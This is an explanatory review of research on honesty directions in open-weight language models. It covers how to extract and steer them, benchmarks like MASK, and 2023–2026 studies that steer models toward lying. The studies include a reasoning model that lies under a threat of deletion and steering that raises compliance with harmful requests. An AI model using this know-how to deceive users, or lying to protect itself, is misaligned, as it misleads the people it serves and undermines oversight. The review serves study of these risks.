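# Honesty directions as dual-use tools in open-weight language models

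## Directions in a model's activations, and why open weights matter

An honesty direction is a vector, a fixed list of numbers, that researchers can extract from a language model's internal activity. Adding a multiple of the vector to that activity while the model runs makes the model more honest, and subtracting it makes the model less honest. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, users can choose whether to add or subtract the vector, and nobody can stop them.

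Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, got a model to make honest statements by adding such a vector and to lie by subtracting it. They wanted to detect and correct lying, but the same arithmetic can be used to cause it. Understanding that arithmetic requires some knowledge of how a language model computes.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token at a time. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron transforms the list at each position separately. Each module adds its output to the list it received. Researchers call the sum of the token's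 original numbers and everything the layers have added so far the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) links the name to the modules adding to their input instead of replacing it.

The numbers in the stream at a given layer are the model's activations for that piece of text. Unlike the weights, which are parameters set by training and stay the same for every text, activations are computed anew for each text and exist only while the model is running. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a vector that an outsider inserts at one layer remains part of the total. Later layers process it just as they would a vector written by an earlier layer.

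A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Single entries make poor units of study. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and nothing in the residual stream's computation favours one axis over another. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept instead corresponds to a direction, so that adding the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and measuring how far an activation extends along it shows roughly how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and has many counterexamples. The weak version covers only some concepts, which is enough for a method that steers honesty if honesty is one of them.

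### Estimating a direction from contrasting examples

The usual methods start with two sets of examples, one in which the model behaves honestly and one in which it behaves dishonestly. The sets are otherwise as similar as possible. Researchers record the model's activations for both.

The simplest method takes the average activation of each set and subtracts:

v = (honest mean) − (dishonest mean)

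Subtraction roughly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as grammar and subject matter. The method is old for the field but still in use; *How to train your model organism* (2026) computes its honesty direction this way. Subtracting in the other order gives −v, so anyone who publishes how to compute the honest direction also publishes how to compute its opposite.

Zou and colleagues mostly used a different method. They paired the examples, took the difference within each pair, and computed the first principal component of those differences, which is the line along which they vary most. This line has no inherent direction, so researchers need a few labelled examples to determine which end means "honest". The method still needs little data, typically 5 to 128 examples.

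A direction can also come from a linear classifier, which researchers call a probe. The probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The sign of the total determines the predicted class. The learned weights form a vector that points from one class towards the other.

These methods can find directions that differ in how well they steer a model. Zou and colleagues compared several of them on a different property, utility (how good or bad a described situation is), in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gave the direction that best classified unseen examples, yet strengthening or suppressing that direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means and the first principal component did well at both classification and steering. A direction can therefore track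 a property without influencing it, so a high classification score is only weak evidence that steering will work. Testing this requires pushing the model's activations along the direction and checking whether its behaviour changes.

### Steering and ablation

Steering is that push. While the model runs, the operator replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + a·v

where a is a number of the operator's choosing. Its sign sets which way behaviour moves and its size sets how far. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

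h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v))·v

Here h·v is the dot product, which one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding up.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the honest activations average (3, 1) and the dishonest ones average (1, 1). The difference between these averages is v = (2, 0), whose second coordinate is zero because the averages agree there. A new activation, (1.5, 4), has a dot product of 3 with v, and the squared length of v is 4, so ablation subtracts three quarters of v, leaving (0, 4).

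| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, a = +1 | (1.5, 4) + (2, 0) | (3.5, 4) |
| Steering, a = −1 | (1.5, 4) − (2, 0) | (−0.5, 4) |
| Ablation | (1.5, 4) − 0.75·(2, 0) | (0, 4) |

The midpoint between the two means is 2 on the first coordinate, so the activation starts slightly on the dishonest side. Steering with a = +1 moves it past the honest mean, and steering with a = −1 moves it past the dishonest mean. The second coordinate, which might represent the topic of conversation, stays at 4 throughout.

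Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so an honest and a dishonest activation stay the same distance apart, and subtracting the vector undoes the change. Ablation sets the coordinate along the honesty direction to zero. An honest activation at (3, 4) and a dishonest one at (1, 4) both become (0, 4), so they can no longer be told apart. Zero is not neutral in this example because it lies beyond the dishonest mean, so ablation should not be read as making the model "neither honest nor dishonest". The model's behavior after ablation depends on how its later layers use that coordinate.

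In practice, a vector derived from one set of examples may fail on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that steering can change several features at once, so the model's behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the intended concept. In the experiments in *How to train your model organism*, scaling the honesty vector beyond a certain size frequently made the model's output incoherent. A steered model that gives wrong answers may therefore be incoherent rather than dishonest, which is one reason to define dishonesty carefully.

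### Honesty, accuracy and refusal

A model is honest if it does not assert what it represents as false, and accurate if what it represents as true is true. A model that consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is inaccurate but honest when it tells a user "Sydney". If a second model represents the capital correctly as Canberra but tells the user "Sydney", its belief is accurate and its statement is dishonest. Zou and colleagues make much the same distinction, using "truthful" for a model that avoids false statements and "honest" for one that asserts what it thinks is true.

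Refusal is a third property. A model that declines a request makes no claim about the subject, so it is neither lying nor telling the truth about it. Researchers have found a separate direction for refusing harmful requests, and intervening on it can strongly change how often a model refuses. Refusal and honesty can each occur without the other. For example, a model that lies may still refuse to help with a crime.

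Ignorance and lying both produce false statements, but accuracy on true-false questions can help distinguish them. A model that does not know the answers scores about 50%. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to lie and often saw it score below 5%, compared with over 95% when they instructed it to be honest. To be wrong that reliably, the model must work out the right answer and then negate it. Results from probes on its activations are consistent with this. Many probes trained to recognise true statements during honest runs also worked during lying runs in the earlier layers, but in later layers many gave the opposite of the correct answer.

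### How MASK tests for lying

Because most questions are not true-false and most lies are told without an instruction to lie, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying more generally. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) contains 1,500 examples, 500 of which the developers hold back to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Each example centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

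To find out what the model believes, the testers ask about the proposition three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the proposition has only two possible values. Ren and colleagues define a belief as an answer that the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure to say otherwise, which avoids the disputed question of whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. Separately, the testers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a falsehood would serve some other goal, such as drafting a press statement. A second language model then translates every response into a value of the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. If the belief differs from the known answer, the model is inaccurate, which is scored separately.

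Across 27 models, accuracy scores rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty scores tended to fall (−0.60). The measurement is decent but not precise. Hand labels on 150 examples matched the automated verdict 86.4% of the time, and when the testers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the verdict in 83.6% of cases.

Ren and colleagues score honesty as the share of examples in which a model does not lie. Evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no stable belief do not count as lies, so the score overstates how often models are honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least of the ten models they list, in 26.6% of examples, for an honesty score of 73.4%. No model in their comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. A steering vector that only made a model more evasive would raise its score.

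MASK has become a benchmark for steering experiments, including *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which covers seven open-weight models. If researchers also steer the model during the neutral questions, a push towards dishonesty could change both answers in the same way, and the model would score as honest because its answers match. It is safer to measure the model's beliefs without steering.

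### What a holder of weights can do

Someone who uses a hosted model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back, while the activations stay on the company's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download and finally releases that include the training data and code. At the fourth level, users can fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), but the company still runs it. Outsiders can ordinarily use steering and ablation only from the fifth level, where they can download the weights.

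With the weights, a user can record activations, estimate a direction, and add or subtract it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other things a user can do: retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent with access to tools, and pass the result on. None of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs don't prevent it, because they sit outside the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship such filters with the weights, but a user can trivially switch them off.

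A company that hosts its model keeps those filters in place. It can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, limit the rate of requests, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded still work.

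Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the research organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that the burden therefore falls on what the developer does before release.

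The contrast between hosted and open-weight models has limits. Prompts can get round a hosted model's safeguards, and researchers have shown that fine-tuning through a company's own interface can undo safety training. The company itself holds the weights and can add or subtract any direction it finds, so hosting leaves that choice with one organisation. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced actors. Smaller models, including most of those in the honesty experiments, are much easier to run and modify.

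The same access makes the protective research possible outside the companies. Tse and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of openness because some of it needs the model's parameters, which a text interface does not provide. Zou and colleagues extracted their honesty vectors from open-weight models, and Campbell and colleagues worked on Llama 2. Neither group could have recorded activations through a chat window alone.

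## The first honesty vectors, 2023 and 2024

Researchers were already steering language models when Zou and colleagues published their paper in October 2023. Kenneth Li and co-authors had edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful, and Alex Turner and co-authors had steered models with the difference between the activations for two prompts. Zou and colleagues cite both. They introduced the name "representation engineering" for a broader programme of reading a property from a model's activations and then controlling it by changing those activations. Honesty was their first detailed example.

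### Reading honesty and flagging lies

To find an honesty vector, the team gave a chat model true statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The resulting vector separated new examples of the two kinds with over 90% accuracy. This test was fairly easy because the new examples came with the same kind of instruction as the original ones.

A harder test gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. A 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model admitted to a teacher that it had copied homework in one answer and told the police that a killing was self-defence in another. The honesty readings for the two answers differed visibly.

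The team then built a lie detector that scores every token. In one scenario, the model played a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade of D−. The model reported it truthfully, but the detector still showed some dishonesty there. The model had given "D" a probability of 39.8% and "C" 37.3%, so it came close to giving a false grade. When the prompt added that the student could not risk a bad grade, the model reported a B+ and the detector showed more dishonesty.

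The detector also fired when the model was only discussing lying, for instance when it remarked that claiming a better grade might be tempting. Zou and colleagues left a full evaluation to later research.

### Adding and subtracting the vector

Zou and colleagues report that adding the vector produced honest statements "in all cases". In their example, the model correctly named Everest as the world's highest mountain by default, but gave a false answer when they subtracted the vector. When they prompted the model to lie, adding the vector made it answer truthfully.

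The evidence that subtracting the honesty vector makes a model lie consists of demonstrations like this one. The paper does not report the number of attempts or the success rate, so it shows that subtraction can produce a lie but not how often it does.

Researchers tested the honest direction on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. The standard multiple-choice score counts how often the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer. On this score, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model got 29.9%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored 59.2% when asked to rate how truthful each answer was. It scored between 65.9% and 69.8% when the researchers used a truthfulness direction to read its judgement from its activations, depending on which examples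 they had used to find the direction.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the larger model is dishonest because it often knows the right answer and knowingly gives another. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion. The standard score measures the probability the model assigns to an answer as text. People often write down misconceptions, so a model can assign one a high probability without asserting it to anyone.

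Steering closed part of the gap:

| Llama 2 chat model | No steering | Fixed honesty vector | Vector recomputed for each input | Trained adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points came from recomputing the vector for each input. The team ran the model under two contrasting instructions and steered with the difference, which took more than three times the usual computation. A single fixed vector gained only 3.1 and 6.5 points, but this was still better than prompting the model to be truthful, which did not raise the score.

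The adapters in the last column are small sets of extra weights, trained to reproduce the effect of steering. A user can merge them into the model, which makes the effect permanent without any intervention while the model runs. This was already possible in 2023. The team published no version of this table for steering towards dishonesty.

### The same method on other traits

The team did measure the effect of steering in both directions for power-seeking and immorality. They trained adapters for Llama 2 chat models and had the models play 30 text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores how far a player seeks power and behaves immorally. The smaller model's immorality score was 100.2 without intervention, 110.0 when the adapters pushed it up and 93.5 when they pushed it down. In the 13-billion-parameter model, pushing the score up raised it only slightly, from 96.6 to 97.6, while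 pushing it down lowered it to 92.4.

In another lopsided result, subtracting a direction for memorised text cut the share of famous quotations that a Llama 2 model completed word for word from 89.3% to 47.6%. Subtracting a direction drawn from literary openings instead cut it to 37.9%. Adding either direction did not raise the share, though 89.3% left little room for an increase. Success in adding or subtracting a direction is therefore weak evidence of how well the opposite operation will work, including for honesty directions.

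For harmlessness, the team tested only the protective use. They amplified a Vicuna model's representation of whether a request was harmful. This raised the refusal rate from 16% to 83% against an automated attack that appends a nonsensical string to harmful requests, but lowered the share of harmless requests the model followed from 98% to 92%.

The paper's clearest evidence of potential misuse came from its work on emotions. Adding a happiness vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised its compliance with a set of harmful instructions from 0% to 100%, while adding a sadness vector left compliance at 0%. Zou and colleagues write that people might use emotional manipulation to get around a model's alignment.

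The risk assessment at the end of the paper hardly touches on this and does not discuss someone subtracting an honesty vector on purpose. It concentrates on AI systems that deceive their developers, which the method should make less likely. The only added danger it lists is that people may worry less about such deception and race harder to build AI.

Turner and co-authors had already steered models towards other concepts before the first honesty vectors, but honesty research helped turn the technique into a recognised field. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, describes the method as deriving a vector for a concept and using it to suppress or promote that concept. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, keeps the division into reading and control.

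### Early commentary

The blogger Scott Alexander introduced the work to a general audience in *The Road To Honest AI*, which described both adding and subtracting the honesty vector. He hoped the method would help people notice AI systems plotting against them, but he doubted that suppressing bad behaviour would be enough without understanding what generates it. He also asked whether a power-seeking vector makes a model seek power or only makes it talk about power.

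Alexander concluded that a model that makes things up is lying, because the honesty signal drops when it does. This goes well beyond the evidence, since the detector also fires when a model merely discusses lying. Alexander begins his article with scammers who might train an AI to dupe their victims, but he does not consider that a scammer could subtract the honesty vector.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* that the paper had not shown much improvement over linear probes, an already well-known method for reading a model's activations. He credited the paper with a useful framework and with combining reading and control in one method, which he thought might need fewer examples than other methods. For control, he argued that the natural comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour,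 and that the paper lacked this comparison.

Greenblatt also offered a different explanation of why steering works. The vector might make the model process the text as though it already contained lies, and the model would then continue by lying. A vector could represent "I have already lied" without representing "I am about to lie." Such a vector could still be used to produce false output, but it might not help someone catch a lie before the model tells it.

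### Training the vector into the weights

*Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) compared honesty vectors with fine-tuning. Ackerman extracted the vectors from Llama-2-13b-chat, a safety-trained open-weight model, used them to steer the model toward honesty or dishonesty, and then trained them into its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for producing particular tokens, whereas representation tuning mainly rewards activations that point in the same direction as the chosen vector. It also gives a smaller reward for the right tokens, to keep the output coherent.

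Steering lasts only while someone intervenes in the running model. Tuning changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the tuned model gets the altered behaviour, even without knowing that a vector was involved. Ackerman publicly posted both the honest and the dishonest tuned models.

For comparison, Ackerman used ordinary fine-tuning to train other copies to choose either the correct or the incorrect answer to simple true-or-false questions. On similar questions, representation tuning and ordinary fine-tuning were both more effective than steering at making the model answer wrongly. On a harder set of misconceptions and superstitions from TruthfulQA, steering had little effect, but representation tuning for honesty significantly improved the model's answers. Representation tuning for dishonesty made the model endorse far more false beliefs than before, and more than ordinary fine-tuning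 for lying did.

Ackerman also used two small sets of open-ended prompts, one of 20 morally ambiguous questions and one of 21 situations in which a lie would be useful, such as a travel agent being asked about complaints against a resort. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, compared each altered model's answers with the original's and picked the more honest one. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the result was a tie if its choice changed with the order. The table gives the share of prompts on which the altered model moved in the intended direction, with Claude's result first and GPT-4's second.

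| Method | Towards honesty, ambiguous questions | Towards honesty, useful lies | Towards dishonesty, ambiguous questions | Towards dishonesty, useful lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 60% / 50% | 62% / 52% | 80% / 85% | 71% / 52% |
| Representation tuning | 65% / 60% | 71% / 76% | 65% / 70% | 86% / 81% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% / 30% | 33% / 38% | 30% / 40% | 38% / 43% |

Steering towards honesty never produced a statistically significant difference from the original model, while steering towards dishonesty did in three of the four comparisons. On this evidence, the vector was at least as effective for harm as for protection, perhaps because a safety-trained model has more room to get worse than to improve. Representation tuning produced a significant difference in every comparison, and ordinary fine-tuning produced none. The differences between representation tuning and steering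 were too small to confirm with these samples.

This partly meets Greenblatt's request for a baseline, but the baseline was weak. The ordinary fine-tuning taught the model only to pick one of two labelled answers, so it is unsurprising that the training did not carry over to open conversation. Fine-tuning on written-out lies might have done much better.

The ratings also measure something broader than honesty. When asked about a lost wallet full of cash, the dishonesty-tuned model said it would keep the money and make up an excuse if confronted. The reply describes bad conduct, but it need not contain anything the model represents as false. The travel-agent prompts come closer to testing for lies, because the model speaks directly to the person it might mislead.

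### Resistance to later steering

In the forum version of *Representation Tuning*, written as a course project in June 2024, Ackerman also steered the honesty-tuned model towards dishonesty. It was more resistant to this steering than the original model, and the difference was statistically significant on the TruthfulQA questions. A model trained to give true answers through ordinary fine-tuning showed no such resistance.

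This was an early sign that a developer might build honesty into open weights in a way that survives an attempt to subtract it. But the resistance was partial, and the vector was imprecise. Steering towards dishonesty on simple facts tended to make the model call every claim false, and the models tuned for dishonesty either did the same or answered almost at random. The later paper extracted the vector differently and got much cleaner results on simple facts, but it left robustness to steering for future work.

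Jan Wehner, a doctoral student at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, objected that the test favoured the honesty-tuned model because its training had pushed it away from the same vector that the steering then applied. An attacker who holds the weights can extract a fresh vector from the tuned model or fine-tune the model again, but Ackerman tried neither.

Wehner also asked for a fuller check of the model's abilities. Ackerman had measured only perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, and found it almost unchanged, though the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in wording.

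Neither Ackerman nor Zou and colleagues compared subtracting the vector with telling the model to lie. Campbell and colleagues found that prompting alone could make a Llama 2 model lie. In *AxBench*, Wu et al. (2025) later tested steering on many concepts and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. If lying follows the same pattern, a vector adds little when a model lies on request, though it could add more when a model refuses. Alexander mentions that GPT-4 would not lie to him even when he asked. By the end of 2024, neither vector experiment had shown whether subtracting an honesty vector could overcome such a refusal.

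## Two 2025 experiments that steered models toward lying

Two papers in 2025 measured how often steered models lie. A group at Peking University steered a reasoning model toward deception in June, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University steered a smaller chat model both toward and away from deception in September. In their main steering tests, the prompts included instructions or permission to lie, so the main figures do not measure how often steering makes an otherwise honest model lie.

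### A model with orders to lie

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, and distinguishes lying from hallucination, the field's word for unintended falsehoods. The paper treats a wrong answer to a plain question as a hallucination. It calls a wrong answer a lie when the model can answer the question correctly but the prompt gives it a reason to deceive, such as an instruction or the goal of selling a product.

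The team first looked for where the model forms its lies. Chat models process a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. When the researchers decoded the activations at those tokens, they found candidate lies before the model began its reply. When the model was told to lie about the capital of Australia, for example, the candidates included "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Switching off part of the computation at those tokens often made the model tell the truth, but had much less effect on answers that were already truthful.

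Lying also depended on few components. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units within its attention modules, and disabling 12 of them cut lying to the level of ordinary mistakes. When the researchers asked for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos, the unaltered model described him as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads disabled, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

Disabling heads can only reduce lying, so Huan and colleagues extracted a vector that could steer the model either way. They used pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth, much as Zou and colleagues had done. The model answered honestly 20% of the time without steering, 60% with the vector at +1 (towards honesty) and 0% at −1 (towards lying).

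The model had instructions to lie in all three conditions. Without steering, it still answered honestly a fifth of the time, and subtracting the vector reduced that to 0%. Subtraction therefore made a model that was already lying do so more reliably. The experiment does not show that subtraction would also induce lies in a model that a user had asked to be truthful. A 0% honesty rate also doesn't have to mean 100% lies, since the team notes that steered models can refuse or produce gibberish.

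The paper includes a check of general ability in which the model was not told to lie. This check is the closest thing in the paper to an uninstructed test, and it uses MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many academic and professional subjects.

| Steering | −0.5 | None | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 57.1% | 61.3% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Steering the model towards lying lowered its MMLU accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while an equal push towards honesty lowered it by 1.9. That looks more like mild damage than lying. Consistent lying should have brought accuracy well below chance (25% on four-option questions), as it did when Campbell and colleagues instructed a Llama 2 model to lie. But this push was only half the strength that reduced honesty to 0% (−1), and the paper reports no MMLU score at that full strength.

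### Kinds of lie, and a salesperson

Huan and colleagues also extracted directions for particular kinds of lie. One direction separates white lies, which are meant kindly, from malicious lies. Another separates lies of commission (stating a falsehood) from lies of omission (leaving out something important). They instructed the model to tell each kind of lie and measured how often it did so on 100 examples per kind.

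| Condition | White | Malicious | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 34% | 56% | 75% | 96% |
| Steering towards this kind | 44% | 71% | 95% | 98% |
| Steering away from it | 9% | 5% | 6% | 13% |

Steering away from each kind of lie had a larger effect than steering towards it, even for white lies, whose rate had far more room to rise than to fall. This doesn't show that honesty is easier to produce than lying, because the researchers assumed that the two kinds in each pair sit at opposite ends of one direction. Steering away from white lies therefore means steering towards malicious ones, and the fall in white lies from 34% to 9% may mean that the model told malicious lies instead. In one example, a user had baked a slightly burnt cake that tasted bad. Steering towards malice produced a false story about lead paint in the batter, while steering the other way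 produced false, lavish praise.

In their last experiment, Huan and colleagues gave the model a motive to lie. It played a salesperson who knew a product's faults. Another model played a buyer who had heard a rumour about one of those faults and asked about it over three rounds. One judge model scored the salesperson's honesty by comparing its statements with the product's true specifications. A second judge saw only the conversation and scored how well the product came across. They repeated this with 20 seller personalities, from one who would sell at any cost to one who valued the long-term relationship.

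Without steering, more honest sellers got lower sales scores. Steering towards honesty usually lowered sales scores further, but at a given level of honesty, steered sellers scored higher on sales than sellers whose personality had been changed instead. In one conversation, the product was a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users, and the buyer had sensitive skin. The unsteered seller began by reassuring the buyer and admitted the problem only later. The steered seller disclosed it in its first answer and scored higher on both honesty (7 against 4) and sales (4 against 3).

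Steering towards dishonesty did not improve the trade-off at most levels of honesty. It did raise the sales score of the least honest sellers, which is the result a fraudster would care about. The researchers tested only one strength of dishonest steering in this experiment, half that of their weakest honest steering, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. Huan and colleagues warn that a malicious user could reverse the vectors to mass-produce false information.

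### A reasoning model under threat

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, used QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check the reasoning as well as the answer. Wang and colleagues define strategic deception as a falsehood told to serve a goal, where the written reasoning includes both the truth and the decision to say something else.

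In their first setting, the researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions about facts such as where a company has its headquarters. The prompt included the relevant fact and a threat to delete the model if it revealed the truth. Under this threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time in every subject area. The researchers then extracted a vector from the difference between the model's activations with and without the threat.

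The reported accuracy in detecting deception is 89%. In the yes-or-no setting, the detection test compared prompts that contained the threat with prompts that did not. The detector may therefore have detected the threat as much as the lie, and a threat can be found by reading the prompt, without access to activations.

For the steering test, the researchers replaced the threat with a statement that the model could choose whether to lie. The model never lied under this prompt without steering. When the researchers added the vector, the model gave the false answer 40% of the time, and 8% of its responses broke the required format. A program scored each answer against the known truth.

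Wang and colleagues overstate this result by describing it as deception without explicit prompts. The prompt didn't order the model to lie, but it did mention lying and allow it. In one of their examples, the steered model's reasoning interprets the permission as a hint that the user wants a lie, and the model complies. The steering may have changed how the model interpreted an odd prompt. A prompt that didn't mention lying would have ruled out this explanation.

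Other examples don't fit the paper's definition of deception. When asked whether Malawi is a country, the steered model concluded "Yes" in its reasoning and then answered "No". The researchers take this to mean that steering can hide a harmful choice from the written reasoning. It could also mean that steering disrupted the step from reasoning to answer. Either way, the reasoning contains no decision to deceive, but the 40% figure counts any false answer.

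Yes-or-no questions bring a further problem, because a vector might simply favour one answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), changing the sign of a vector raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432 out of 504 on trials where one answer was correct, but every reply stayed false on trials where the other answer was correct. The first group alone would suggest that the vector controls truthfulness. Wang and colleagues give one overall rate, so a bias towards "Yes" or "No" could account for some of their 40%.

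In the second setting, a role-play, the model was a professional with a guilty secret, such as a contractor who ignores load-bearing requirements, and a user asked a question that might expose it. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored each reply from 0 (truthful) to 1 (completely deceptive).

| Condition | Average deception score |
|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest, no steering | 0.53 |
| Permission to lie, no steering | 0.70 |
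| Permission to lie, steering towards honesty | 0.59 |
| Permission to lie, steering towards dishonesty | 0.83 |

Steering with the vector raised and lowered the dishonesty score as intended, but an ordinary instruction to be honest improved honesty more. The scores are open to doubt. In one example, a customer asks why a wall is sagging. The unsteered model blames the foundations and scores 0.8. The model steered towards dishonesty jokes that the wall is "settling into its new personality" and mentions that the builders may have removed some support beams. It scores 0.95, although it reveals more of the truth. The judge may have been penalizing flippancy.

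Neither paper reports what happens when a random vector of the same size replaces the steering vector. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the vector's direction and how much would come from any disturbance of that size.

### Whether the two signs are equally strong

The two papers differ on which steering sign had the larger measured effect. In Huan and colleagues' main test, the honest sign raised the honesty rate from 20% to 60%, while the dishonest sign lowered it to 0%, the lowest possible rate. In Wang and colleagues' role-play, the dishonest sign moved the score slightly more than the honest sign did (0.13 against 0.11), even though the score started much closer to the dishonest end.

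There is some reason to expect honesty to have the advantage over deception. In *Think Before You Lie*, a Google DeepMind study, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option. The researchers then reworded the dilemma, sampled the answer again, or added random noise to the activations. In all three tests, deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

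They argue that this happens because deceptive answers occupy smaller and more scattered regions of activation space, so a small disturbance is more likely to move the model out of them. To test this, they took pairs of activations that led to the same recommendation and moved step by step from one to the other. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the recommendation stayed the same along the whole path for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs.

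A simpler explanation could account for part of the gap. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, so the dilemmas where they recommended deception may often have been close calls, which flip easily. Yuan and colleagues reply that reasoning turned different models towards honesty on different dilemmas, which suggests that the dilemmas themselves were not the cause. But a dilemma can be a close call for one model and not for another, so the simpler explanation is still possible.

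Their result also concerns accidental disturbances, whereas steering is deliberate and continues for as long as the operator wants. A well-chosen vector may still easily put a model into a state that random noise would disrupt, and keep it there. And the study measured which option a model recommends to someone else, not whether the model itself lies.

A fair comparison of positive and negative steering needs a baseline from which scores can rise or fall, such as the one in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026). Luikham, an independent researcher, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury will bring heavy fines. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for omission. Luikham extracted separate sets of vectors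 from the model's instructed and uninstructed lies.

| Behaviour and source of the vector | No steering | Towards honesty | Towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, instructed lies | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| Omission, uninstructed lies | 49.7 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Fabrication, instructed lies | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| Fabrication, uninstructed lies | 6.2 | 3.6 | 45.9 |

The omission score started almost exactly in the middle of its range, and the two steering signs had about equally strong effects on it. One vector moved the score down by 32 points and up by 26, and the other moved it down by 36 and up by 38. The fabrication score had far more room to move in the dishonest direction, and steering moved it further that way.

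The same experiment offers some support for Yuan and colleagues. When the unsteered model fabricated an answer, random vectors made it honest in 35% of cases on average, compared with 97% for the vector from instructed lies. Random vectors hardly ever turned honest answers into fabricated ones, and the average fabrication score stayed within a few points of where it began. Lies may therefore be fragile but still not hard to produce on purpose, and how hard they are to produce matters more to someone who holds the weights and chooses the vector.

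### Lying or obeying

Huan and colleagues' vector comes from the difference between a model told to lie and one told to tell the truth. Those two states differ in the instruction given as well as in honesty. In *Caught and Corrected*, an article about research at the company CapSen AI, Glover objects that a direction built this way may therefore encode compliance with the word "lie" rather than deception itself.

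That reading fits Huan and colleagues' results well. If subtracting the vector strengthens obedience to an order to lie, that would explain why honesty fell from 20% to 0%. If adding it weakens obedience, that would explain why honesty rose. The vector also had little effect on MMLU, as expected, since there was no order to lie. The salesperson experiment counts somewhat against the objection because steering made sellers more honest when they had a motive to lie but no explicit order. But a seller's personality is also an instruction, and some of the personalities came close to being orders to deceive.

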